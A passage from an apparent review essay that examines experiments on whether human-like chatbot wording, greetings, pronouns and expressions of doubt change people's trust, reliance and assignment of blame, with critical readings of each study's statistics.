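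This is the best evidence in the study that a description can affect reliance, but mind attribution probably does not explain it, because the machine video did not lower mind attribution in the first experiment. The video taught people that a model produces text one probable word at a time, with some randomness, which gives them a reason to check whether the end of an answer fits the beginning. It is unclear whether the extra caution led to better answers. Theta's self-contradictory answers were right as often as its consistent ones, and participants as a whole got about 45% of questions right with either kind.

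A little experience with Theta also seemed to weaken the companion video's effect. Some participants answered the questions before rating the mental capacities of language models, and others afterwards. Among those who had watched the companion video, cognitive ratings averaged 5.41 for people who had already used Theta's answers and 5.83 for people who had not. That 0.42-point gap is not much smaller than the 0.53-point gap in cognitive ratings between the companion group and everyone else in the first experiment. The result was exploratory and only just significant. Theta also contradicted itself in half of its answers, which few real products do. But if the result holds up, an introduction to a chatbot matters most to people who haven't used it yet.

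### Intelligence, feeling and advice

The most detailed study of the link from beliefs about AI minds to AI use is *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), which did not manipulate wording. The researchers analysed data from 410 American adults, whom they recruited in the summer of 2024 to match the US population in age and gender. Each participant made 40 choices about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each choice, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own.

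The advice really came from people who had done the task earlier, which let the researchers control its quality. It was right 62.5% of the time, almost as often as the participants' own first choices (62.7%). When the two conflicted, participants switched to the advice 58% of the time. Their final answers were 63.1% correct, which was almost no improvement.

Before or after this task, participants rated ChatGPT on a scale from 1 to 100 for consciousness and for 20 other mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, such as planning, knowing and memory, and ten concerned experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. For consciousness, 43% of participants chose the lowest possible rating.

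Among people who thought ChatGPT had hardly any capacity for experience, those who rated its intelligence 25 points higher switched to its answer about 8 percentage points more often when it disagreed with them. People who rated its capacity for experience higher took its advice slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional machine to be volatile or biased, which would give them a reason to ignore it on factual questions. They add that the pattern might differ for advice about relationships or mental health, where a capacity for emotion could seem more relevant.

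People who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), but they were no more likely to take it. The data were about 50 times as likely if consciousness ratings and advice-taking were unrelated as if they rose together. A researcher who had used only the questionnaire would have concluded that people who see consciousness in a chatbot rely on it more.

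People who said they trusted ChatGPT more on this particular task tended to take its advice more often (a correlation of 0.58). But a general statement of trust may reflect warmth towards a system as much as readiness to act on its output.

### Warmth makes a chatbot seem human, and competence makes people trust it

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) experimentally varied a chatbot's behavior. The 115 participants, mostly students, each had 18 short exchanges with Google's Gemini 2.0, more than 2,000 in total. For about half of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show low, medium or high levels of warmth and competence. For the rest, they set the same levels for cognitive empathy (working out what the user feels) and affective empathy (seeming to share the feeling).

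| Change in ratings from the lowest to the highest level, on 7-point scales | Human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No clear effect | +2.31 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No clear effect |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |

Competence had by far the largest effect on trust, but the researchers detected no effect of competence on how human the chatbot seemed. Users found a chatbot more human when it showed affective empathy, meaning it appeared to share their feelings, but they did not trust it more. This agrees with the difference that Colombatto and colleagues found between intelligence and experience. Because the researchers set the levels of competence and empathy themselves, the chatbot's behaviour is the likely cause of these effects.

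The results are weaker evidence about the effects of descriptions. A chatbot instructed to be incompetent gives worse answers, so people should trust it less, but writing that a model "understands" chemistry does not make it better at chemistry. Warmth in a chatbot's output, such as a greeting or a friendly tone, also differs from a journalist's choice of verb, because the user encounters it directly and may respond socially without forming any view of the system's mind.

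People can attribute more of a mind to an AI and yet trust it less. In an experiment reported in Hüholt's dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 2026), 179 students used ChatGPT for two tasks typical of computers (coding and searching for information) and two more typical of people (discussing mental health and a moral question). After the more human tasks, the students rated ChatGPT 0.30 points higher for experience and 0.13 points higher for agency (abilities such as planning), but trusted it 0.16 points less.

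Within this overall drop, students who attributed more mind to ChatGPT tended to trust it more. Hüholt's statistical model splits the effect of the task into these parts:

−0.22 (direct effect) + 0.04 (through agency) + 0.03 (through experience) ≈ −0.16

The figures do not add up exactly because of rounding. In Hüholt's study, human tasks raised mind attribution but lowered trust, presumably because students doubted that software should judge a moral question, however much of a mind it seemed to have. If she had recorded only mind attribution and trust, she would have found that they rise together and might have expected human tasks to raise both. Changing a description, like changing a task, changes many things at once.

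Hüholt also counted emotional words in ChatGPT's replies. They were about four times as common in the human tasks, but she found no sign that they led students to attribute more experience to ChatGPT. The subject of the conversation alone may have had that effect.

### Why the correlation does not settle the matter

People who think a chatbot is intelligent rely on it more. This correlation could arise in several ways, so it doesn't show that wording which makes a chatbot sound more intelligent will make people rely on it more.

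Both the belief and the reliance could come from experience. Someone who has had good answers from ChatGPT for a year has reason to think it intelligent and to take its advice, and reading an article that says ChatGPT "knows" things may not strengthen either. Reliance could also lead to the belief, if people who depend on a system come to think well of it. Colombatto and colleagues found no sign of this in their experiment, where people rated ChatGPT's intelligence about the same before and after the advice task. But the task was 40 questions about population, which is a small part of anyone's experience with chatbots.

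In the same study, people who often used social AI (companion apps such as Replika) attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took its advice less often. Their beliefs may have made them sceptical of its facts, or people who seek out companion apps may differ from others in ways that affect both their beliefs and how they respond to advice.

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) shows how much a correlation and an experimental effect can differ. In the experiment, 1,256 people received investment advice from a chatbot. The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's picture (a computer or a photo of a person), name ("bot#156" or "David") and writing style (machine-like or friendly). Participants then rated how human the chatbot seemed and how much they trusted it.

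The friendly style made the chatbot seem slightly more human (d = 0.18). The photo had a smaller, borderline effect, and the name had none. People who found the chatbot more human also had more trust in its competence (correlation 0.39) and its goodwill (0.59). But the design features had no significant effect on either kind of trust. Reani and colleagues conclude that the features affect trust indirectly, by making the chatbot seem more human. Their data are equally consistent with the simpler explanation that some people rate a chatbot highly on everything. Participants rated human-likeness and trust minutes apart in the same questionnaire, so a generous mood or a liking for the chatbot would raise both ratings.

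The null result does not refute the causal account either. If wording or design affects trust only by changing beliefs, its effect is a product:

effect on trust = (effect on beliefs) × (effect of beliefs on trust)

If the whole correlation of 0.59 were causal, which is the most generous assumption, the friendly style would raise trust in the chatbot's goodwill by about 0.1 standard deviations (0.18 × 0.59). Even with more than 600 people on each side of the comparison, the researchers would have missed an effect that small more often than not.

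In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, each additional point in a person's cognitive ratings was associated with 18% higher odds of agreeing with Theta, while emotional ratings had no clear relation to agreement. In the first experiment, the companion video, which calls a language model a friend who truly cares, had raised cognitive ratings by about half a point. If the relation between cognitive ratings and agreement is entirely causal, watching the video to the end should therefore increase agreement from 75% to between 76% and 77%. The margin of error for each group was about five percentage points, so the experiment could not have distinguished this increase from no effect. The estimate still makes a large effect through cognitive ratings unlikely.

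## Do people rely more on an AI that says "I" or sounds friendly?

People do not seem to rely more on an AI because it says "I", and friendly wording has had little or no effect on reliance in experiments. Wording that suggests how likely an answer is to be wrong affects reliance much more. In a test with medical questions, people who saw "I'm not sure, but…" before some of an AI's answers adopted fewer wrong answers, even though the phrase attributes a state of mind to the software.

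### "I" or "the system"

The largest test of the pronoun "I" is *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024), in which 2,165 American adults put 20 preset questions to what looked like a chatbot. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found", depending on the participant's group. Half of the participants also heard a synthetic voice read the answers aloud. The answers were otherwise identical and, as far as the researchers knew, accurate.

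Saying "I" did not make the system seem more human or more trustworthy. It also had no overall effect on how accurate people thought the answers were, how risky they thought an error would be, or whether they said they would check the answers elsewhere. The voice raised the average human-likeness score by about 0.7 points on a scale with a maximum of 25, a small effect (d ≈ 0.17). It also raised ratings of the answers' accuracy, but not of the system's trustworthiness. The sample was large enough to detect the voice's small effect on human-likeness, so the study would very probably have detected a similar effect of saying "I".

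The pronoun seemed to matter for two of the five topics, but in opposite directions. When the system said "I", people rated its answers about medication as more accurate and less risky to rely on, and its answers about careers as less accurate and more risky. In their abstract, Cohn and colleagues mention only the medication result, the one that fits the critics' fear. There is no obvious reason why "I" would make answers seem more reliable about medication but less reliable about careers, so chance may explain both results.

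The experiment also tests only the pronoun, not the effect of describing the software as an agent, because "Here's what the system found" still presents the software as something that finds things. Participants read the same opening words 20 times and may have stopped noticing them. Every answer was accurate, so participants had no chance to over-rely on a wrong one.

### Younger people were more sceptical

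In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the data from 1,485 of these participants, grouped into four generations of similar size. They again found no effect of "I", and no generation responded to it differently from the others. Because the participants and answers are the same, this does not independently confirm the earlier result.

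Age made more difference than either cue. Members of Gen Z, then aged 18 to 26, scored the system's human-likeness about 1.5 points lower than the average of the other three generations, a gap nearly three times the effect of the voice in this sample. They also rated the system as less trustworthy and its answers as less accurate, even though the answers were accurate.

The results give little support to the fear that human-like cues mislead older people more than others. The voice had a similar effect on every generation. Baby Boomers, aged 58 to 77, found the system more human-like than average but its answers less accurate. Older people were more likely to say they would check its answers about health and medication, and less likely to say so about cooking, travel and careers. Cohn and colleagues suggest that the medical answers may have mattered more to older people because they are more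 likely to take several medicines.

### "I'm not sure, but…"

Expressing doubt is different from saying "I". In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. About a quarter worked without AI. The rest saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half were wrong. Everyone could use other sources.

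One group saw the AI's answers with no expression of doubt. Half of the answers shown to another group began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and half of those shown to another began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

| | No AI | AI, no doubt | AI, "I'm not sure" | AI, "It's not clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
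| Correct answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Same answer as the AI when it was wrong | 35.3% | 67.0% | 52.2% | 59.9% |
| Same answer as the AI when it was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

The third row shows overreliance. People without the AI gave the same wrong answer as the AI 35% of the time, and seeing the AI's plain answers raised that rate by about 32 percentage points. First-person doubt removed almost half of that increase. People without the AI were still the most accurate, and they searched the web for 93% of questions, compared with 19% for people who saw the AI's plain answers.

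First-person expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", reduced reliance on the system without making it seem more or less human. Its average human-likeness rating was 3.00 out of 5 with these expressions and 3.07 without any expression of doubt. Participants seem to have taken them as a sign that the answer might be wrong. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 people who had seen it do so said that it had trouble with the question, for example because it had found conflicting answers. Only a few gave reasons such as "to appear more human".

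Kim and colleagues randomly attached the phrase expressing doubt to both right and wrong answers, so participants could not use it to tell which answers were wrong. It helped because it made people more careful with a system that was wrong half the time. The same caution could hurt users of a more accurate system.

A comparison of answers with and without doubt gives a rough idea of the trade-off. In the group that saw impersonal doubt, people were right 15.2 percentage points more often on the AI's wrong answers if those answers carried doubt, and 11.7 points less often on its right answers:

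change in accuracy = 15.2 × (share of AI answers that are wrong) − 11.7 × (share that are right)

On these figures, random doubt improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 43% of the time, or about 31% for first-person doubt. Both estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a mostly accurate system should express doubt mainly where it is likely to be wrong. Studies from 2022 and 2023 cited by Kim and colleagues found that language models then did this poorly. How well a newer model does this therefore matters more to its users than whether it expresses doubt in the first person.

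### Does the "I" in "I'm not sure" matter?

Kim and colleagues conclude that doubt has a stronger effect in the first person. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. Only first-person doubt significantly changed agreement and accuracy compared with no doubt, but the two kinds of doubt did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. They differed significantly only in people's willingness to use the system, which was lower after first-person doubt.

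In the group shown impersonal doubt, agreement fell from 84.7% on answers without doubt to 70.9% on answers with it. In the group shown first-person doubt, agreement fell less, from 79.5% to 73.4%, and that drop could be due to chance.

These results fit together if "I'm not sure" lowers people's opinion of the whole system, while "It's not clear" makes them doubt only the answer that follows. The wording suggests this, since the first phrase describes the speaker and the second describes the question. Participants' explanations also point that way, as about 21% of those who saw first-person doubt attributed it to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal doubt. People who think the AI is limited have reason to be wary even of its confident answers. But the researchers did not set out to test this explanation, and it rests on small differences.

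Other evidence suggests that the confidence an AI expresses matters far more than whether it says "I". In an experiment reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (January 2024), people saw how confidently an AI phrased its answer to a trivia question, then decided whether to rely on it. The paper lists how often they did so for each phrase.

| Phrase | First person? | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|---|
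| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | Yes | 4% |
| "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's" | No | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | Yes | 52% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | Yes | 92% |
| "With high certainty it's" | No | 92% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase, but chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 4% and 92%. "I'm not sure" and "I'm completely sure" both attribute a state of mind to the AI, so a rule against mental language would ban both, even though they have opposite effects on reliance.

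The pronoun may still matter in some cases. Kim and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues (2022) varied whether a program called itself "I" or "ShapeBot" and whether it said "think" or "know", and that both differences affected reliance. Research on human persuasion has found first-person statements more persuasive than impersonal ones. If the same holds for AI, "I'm certain" could increase overreliance, even though "I'm not sure" reduces it.

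### "I'm happy to help!"

"I'm happy to help!" literally reports a feeling, though most people would take it as politeness. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested such greetings in a trivia game with 50 participants. Players saw a question, such as "What is the capital of Estonia?", and only the opening words of an AI agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's…". They could rely on the unseen answer, winning points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or choose to look it up later for no points.

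Each person played with two agents that expressed confidence in the same ways, but one began half of its replies with a greeting. The researchers compared how people rated each agent and how often they relied on it.

| Greeting | Change in warmth | Change in competence | Change in human-likeness | Change in reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm happy to help!" | +49.2% | +7.3% | +15.3% | +2.9% |
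| "I'm glad you're interested in geography!" | +44.8% | +15.3% | +4.4% | +2.5% |
| "Thank you for the question!" | +33.8% | +10.4% | +6.0% | +1.1% |
| "I'm here to help." | +25.5% | +2.8% | +5.3% | +0.1% |
| Average of all five greetings | +33.2% | +8.1% | +4.6% | +1.7% |

A greeting therefore made an agent seem much warmer but hardly changed how much people relied on it. The remaining greeting, a stiff offer to assist, raised reliance by 1.7% even though it made the agent seem 8% less human. This is another reason to doubt that human-likeness explains the small increase.

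Yet Zhou and colleagues also report strong correlations between what people thought of the greeting agent and how much they relied on it. They sorted players into clusters by how differently they had rated the two agents. Across these clusters, changes in reliance correlated with changes in perceived warmth (0.78), human-likeness (0.93) and competence (0.96). Reliance differed by 30% depending on how competent players found the agent. These figures alone don't show that a friendly greeting greatly increases reliance.

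The correlations do not show this. They come from comparing people with each other, as does the link Colombatto and colleagues found between perceived intelligence and advice-taking, and relying on an agent may have led players to rate it as competent. A correlation also measures how closely two things go together, not how much difference the greeting made. Some players may have thought better of the greeting agent and others worse, leaving the average almost unchanged.

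Averaging within clusters inflates the correlations as well. Individual quirks largely cancel out in an average, so clusters follow a pattern much more neatly than people do. Suppose that perceived competence and reliance have a correlation of 0.5 among 50 people. If a researcher sorts them into five groups of ten with similar perceptions, the correlation across the five group averages will be about 0.88:

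0.5 ÷ √(0.5² + (1 − 0.5²) ÷ 10) ≈ 0.88

The relation between any one person's opinion and behaviour is no stronger than before.

In another experiment with the same game, players relied less on a moderately confident phrase, such as "I believe it's", when the agent usually sounded certain than when it usually sounded unsure. People apparently learn how a particular system talks and judge each phrase against that. If so, they would soon learn nothing from an "I think" that appeared in every answer.

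The three 2024 studies of pronouns, expressions of doubt and greetings used preset wording, or phrases from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Participants could not converse with the system. Later researchers had people use a working model.

### A warmer chatbot in six countries

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants talked with it in their country's language for four to five minutes about everyday topics such as food. They all knew they were talking to an AI.

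The researchers varied the chatbot's presentation and sociability independently. The version with the more human-like presentation had a name such as Alex, a human emoji, an informal tone and a varying response speed. The more sociable version showed empathy, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. In every version, the researchers told the model not to claim human characteristics, such as having emotions.

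On a five-point scale of how human the chatbot seemed, the human-like presentation alone raised ratings by 0.20 points, the sociable manner alone by 0.18, and the two together by 0.39. The two effects seem to have added up. The cues did not change how intelligent, competent or conscious people thought the chatbot was.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust with a trust game, in which each participant decided how many of 100 points to give the chatbot. In the usual version of this game, the points given are multiplied and the recipient decides how many to return. People gave almost exactly the same number of points to the most and least human-like chatbots (d = 0.002). The data were 12 to 35 times more likely under no effect than under an effect (Bayes factors), and a further test ruled out a difference as large as d = 0.2.

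This is the strongest evidence so far that a friendlier manner does not by itself increase trust, but the game is very different from ordinary reliance on a chatbot. A person may expect no generosity from a chatbot and still believe what it tells her about a drug. The conversations also gave participants no reason to seek advice. Kadambi and colleagues' participants did report more trust in a warmer chatbot, but they did so in a questionnaire, where liking the chatbot could raise their ratings.

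People sent more messages to the human-like version (d = 0.25), and both sides wrote more. More conversation could lead to more reliance over time, even if people are no more likely to accept any particular answer, but a five-minute chat is too short to test this.

The study reported different effects in different countries. Brazilians who talked to the more human-like chatbot reported more trust and a greater wish to use it again. Japanese participants reported less of both when the chatbot had the human-like presentation without the sociable manner. These differences may be real, but each rests on about 100 people per version. The researchers also made 108 comparisons, estimating the effects of three versions on six outcomes in six countries. If the design had no effect anywhere, about five of these would be statistically significant by chance. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory,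 and the country results need a new test before a company or regulator acts on them.

In an earlier survey, the same researchers asked 1,100 people in ten countries what had made a chatbot seem human or not. Of the respondents, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% the chatbot's understanding of their point of view, and 23% its response speed. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, but when asked directly in a questionnaire, 75% rated the chatbot as conscious or somewhat conscious. People may tick "conscious" for a chatbot that responds well without having thought about whether it has experiences.

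### Pauses, thoughts and reasoning

Response speed, a nonverbal cue, can affect how people judge a chatbot. Felicia Fang-Yi Tan and Oded Nov of New York University gave 240 people identical chatbot answers after different delays. People who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the answers more favourably than people who waited 2 seconds (Neuroscience News, *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better*), and found them more useful and intelligent (Washington Square News, 2026). NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better* explains this by comparing the delay to a pause in conversation, which suggests reflection, and warns that people may trust slow systems too much.

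Cohn and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people trusted a customer-service chatbot more when it used personal pronouns and also took longer to reply. In their own experiment, all participants waited equally long, and the use of "I" made no difference. The delay could therefore have produced the whole effect in the earlier experiment.

Many chatbots now show a label such as "Thinking" and some text while users wait for a reply. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed a habit or a difficult feeling with a chatbot that displayed supportive thoughts, thoughts that drew on expertise, or none. Participants described the chatbot without visible thoughts as less warm and less interested in them. But users could also learn something from the displayed thoughts about how the chatbot was approaching their problem. To isolate the effect of the word "Thinking", researchers would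 have to show it to one group and "Processing" to another during the same wait, with no other text.

The risk is greater when the displayed text argues for an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 saw the answers with a different kind of text.

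| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the full reasoning text accepted more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and no more wrong ones. This result for the full text does not support their conclusion that reasoning texts persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Perhaps participants could follow enough of the mathematics for it to help them. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could produce differences of up to about 14 percentage points. The experiment therefore leaves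 open whether displayed reasoning increases overreliance, and whether arguments on both sides reduce it.

In 83% of cases, participants said that the argument written afterwards helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the full reasoning text. A different model had written that argument, so it could not have been a record of how the answer came about. People can evidently mistake a fluent justification for an account of a thought process, even when it has no mental verbs or "Thinking" label.

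A larger experiment gives clearer evidence that explanations can mislead. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed 308 people right and wrong answers from a fictional model, with or without explanations and links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when it had no explanation.

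## Who is blamed when an AI described as an agent causes harm?

When a report of harm describes an AI as an agent, people who know little about AI may blame the AI more, but the evidence for this is weak. There is even less evidence that this wording reduces blame for the company behind the AI. Blame depends much more on what the AI did, and whether a person told it to, than on this wording.

### The candle and the costume

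The idea that grammar affects blame comes from research on accidents caused by people. Fausey and Boroditsky, in *How much for a transitive?*, had 236 students read about Mrs. Smith, who starts a fire in a restaurant. In the agentive version, "she toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth too". In the non-agentive version, "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited too". Readers of the agentive version blamed her more (an average of 4.83 versus 4.01 on a scale from 1 to 7, d = 0.53) and wanted her to pay 36% more towards the damage.

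The effect persisted when people had other information to go on. In a second experiment, students also learned how much blame an independent panel had assigned to Mrs. Smith, and the agentive version still raised the payment by 26%. In a third, 589 people judged an incident at the 2004 Super Bowl, when the singer Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast on live television. They divided the blame between the two singers and chance. Agentive wording raised Timberlake's share from 30% to 39%, and it made a similar difference whether or not people watched the video. The share for chance fell from 43% to 34%, while Jackson's hardly changed. Critics of agentive language about AI fear a different shift, in which the AI takes blame from the company rather than from chance.

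*Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) confirmed the candle results with a large sample of Americans. Among Croatian students reading in Croatian, it found a smaller effect on blame and none on the payment. The effect seems real in English but may depend on the language.

Outside the laboratory, judgments of blame can also influence how people describe an event. Fausey and Boroditsky found that trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913 ended in a guilty verdict more often when the record contained "broke it" (76%) than when it contained "it broke" (70%). Witnesses may have used agentive verbs for defendants who were guilty. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, people who watched an event and thought the outcome was intentional were more likely to describe it with agentive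 verbs. A journalist who writes that an AI "deleted the files" may likewise have already decided that the AI was at fault.

### The case of "Dr. A.I."

In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) tested agentive framing by having students at the University of South Carolina read one of two versions of a story about a medical chatbot. In the story, several people follow the chatbot's advice and end up in hospital, and one dies.

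| | Agent version | Instrument version |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The model "captured widespread attention" after a company released it | The company "captured widespread attention" after creating the model |
| Purpose | Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" good advice based on "what it knew" about users | Dr. A.I. "was designed to provide" good advice based on "the company's data" about users |
| Harm | Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure" | A recommendation for the cure "was generated by Dr A.I." |

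The students then rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were. They also rated their own experience with AI. Petersen and Almor excluded 35 people who did not finish or could not recall the story, which left 122. They report that students with little AI experience held the AI more responsible after the agent version than after the instrument version, while more experienced students did not (p = 0.032 for the interaction). They suggest that experienced people already have an idea of how AI works, so they depend less on the idea a text gives them.

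The versions differ in more than grammar. Only the agent version uses the mental words "tried" and "knew" and says the AI made "an error", which could reasonably lead a reader to hold it more responsible. The grammatical contrast is also weaker than in the candle story. "The candle toppled" leaves out Mrs. Smith, whereas "was generated by Dr A.I." still names the AI as the source. Fausey and Boroditsky distinguish their contrast from the one between active and passive sentences, so their results give only limited reason to expect an effect here.

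### Averages that barely differ

The average ratings show almost no effect of wording.

| Average responsibility, 1 to 100 | Agent version | Instrument version |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The margin of error for the AI's difference is about 12 points either way, so the averages do not rule out a moderate effect. The company received slightly more blame in the agent version, although Petersen and Almor report that this version lowered its blame. They point out that averages describe these ratings poorly, because many students answered 0, 50 or 100. They therefore used a statistical model that predicts how high a rating is likely to be from the wording, the student's experience and the two in combination. In simplified form, such a model contains this equation:

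effect of wording = a + b × log(experience)

Researchers call *a* the main effect and *b* the interaction. The name "main effect" is misleading here because *a* is the effect when log(experience) equals zero, not the average effect on everyone. Unless the researchers shift the scale first, zero is at the bottom of the scale, so *a* is the effect on people with almost no experience of AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 10, *b* is −10 and the logarithm has base 10. The agent version then adds 10 points of blame for someone whose experience is 1, makes no difference at 10, and subtracts 10 points at 100. The median experience in this study was 10, so the average effect could be near zero even with a "main effect" of 10 points.

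The nearly identical averages are therefore compatible with the reported result for the AI, but only if the wording raised blame among some students and lowered it among others. Petersen and Almor do report an opposite trend among the more experienced students. They suggest that these students held back from blaming the AI because they were unwilling to see it as human-like. That could explain a lack of effect, but it is less clear why the wording would make them blame the AI less than the instrument version did.

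The company result is harder to accept. Petersen and Almor write that all students blamed the company less after the agent version, and that the effect was stronger among more experienced students. But in their model, the main effect of the agent version is negative (z = −2.01) and its interaction with experience is positive (z = 2.42), where z is an estimate divided by its uncertainty. Because the signs are opposite, the effect should shrink as experience grows, and perhaps reverse.

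The models for blaming the AI and blaming the company have the same pattern of signs. In the AI model, the researchers take this pattern to mean that inexperienced students blamed the AI more after the agent version. If they coded the two versions the same way in both models, inexperienced students also blamed the company more after the agent version. This would fit the averages, since most of the students had little experience. It would also mean that the wording did not shift blame from the company to the AI among inexperienced students, who are the readers it is supposed to mislead.

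Even the result for the AI is weak evidence. Experience was not randomly assigned, and students rated it after reading the story, so some other difference between them could explain the interaction. Petersen and Almor argue that their sample was large enough because the estimated effect hardly changed over the last fifteen participants. But each new person has less influence on an estimate as the sample grows, so the estimate will stabilize even if it is still far from the true value. The study gives a good reason to run a larger experiment with people who vary more in experience.

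Students' experience with AI mattered more than the wording. The quarter with the least experience gave the AI an average of 60 points, compared with 34 from the quarter with the most.

### Eye movements

In the doctoral dissertation *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought*, which combines judgments with eye-tracking, Petersen (2025) found that agentive framing can make people hold AI more responsible for good outcomes as well as bad ones. If so, a company that describes its product as an agent may also lose some of the credit for its successes.

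The framing also reduced negative agency bias, the tendency to see an agent behind bad outcomes more readily than behind good ones. Petersen takes this as a sign that readers had come to see the AI as an agent rather than an object. Readers also found it easier to process sentences in which an AI was the subject of a verb that normally needs a living subject.

Measures of reading have an advantage over questionnaires, because people can't easily adjust their eye movements to please a researcher. But reading may become easier without changing what the reader believes about AI. Someone reading fables soon stops stumbling over "the fox replied" without coming to think that foxes talk. Petersen concludes that agentive framing carries a high risk of unconscious anthropomorphism, especially for people who already hold anthropomorphic beliefs. In the "Dr. A.I." study, by contrast, a questionnaire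 about people's general tendency to anthropomorphise did not help predict whom they blamed.

### Does blaming the AI mean blaming people less?

Whether blame for an AI comes at someone else's expense depends partly on how researchers ask. If people must divide 100% of the blame, every point they add to the AI's share has to come from another party:

change for AI + change for company + change for everyone else = 0

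Study participants who divide a fixed amount of blame can blame the AI more only by blaming someone else less, but those who rate each party separately don't face this constraint. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) used both methods in three studies of moral violations by AI, such as a photo app labelling Black people as gorillas.

| Joo's study | What differed | How people assigned blame | Blame for the AI | Blame for the company |
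|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (180 people) | How much mind people themselves saw in the AI | Divided 100% | Higher with more mind | Lower with more mind |
| Second (163 people) | Personal details about the AI | Rated each party from 1 to 7 | Higher | No clear difference |
| Third (101 people) | Personal details and claims about the AI's capacities | Divided 100% | Higher | Lower |

In the first study, each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale was associated with about 4 percentage points more blame for the AI and 3 fewer for the company. In the second study, an experiment, half of the stories gave the AI a name, an age, a dog and a favourite film, which raised its average mind rating from 2.3 to 3.0 out of 7. People blamed the AI in these stories about 0.7 points more. They did not blame the programmers, company or government less, and if anything tended to blame them more.

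In the third study, blame for the company fell again, but so slightly that its statistical significance depends on the choice of test. Joo reported p-values of 0.04 for the AI and 0.045 for the company, using one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. Ordinary two-sided tests would double both values, putting them above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

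The three studies give moderate evidence that people blame an AI more when they see more mind in it. They do not show that this protects companies, because the company's share of the blame fell only when the method required that more blame for the AI meant less for others. The studies also show little about the effect of ordinary wording. The story in the third study describes the AI as "a fun-loving guy who likes to play guitar" and states outright that he "can make intentional decisions". News reports that an AI "decided" something contain much less humanlike description.

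Rating the human and the AI separately can reveal a shift in responsibility between them. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) reports an experiment in which 746 people read about a driver whose car had an AI warning system. When the car crashed with the system on, people rated the AI 47 points more responsible than when it was off, and the driver 28 points less, on 200-point scales. Yet they overwhelmingly described the AI as a tool. It made no difference whether the AI warned the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. People can evidently hold an AI responsible without seeing it as much of an agent, so they may still blame an AI when they attribute less of a mind to it.

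Longin and colleagues also found that participants gave the active AI far more responsibility for avoiding a crash than for failing to prevent one, a difference of 86 points. This makes sense because the assistant gave a warning in both cases, and the driver either avoided the crash or did not. In a follow-up with 194 people, participants did not divide responsibility between the driver and a warning system without AI.

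### When jurors may not blame the AI

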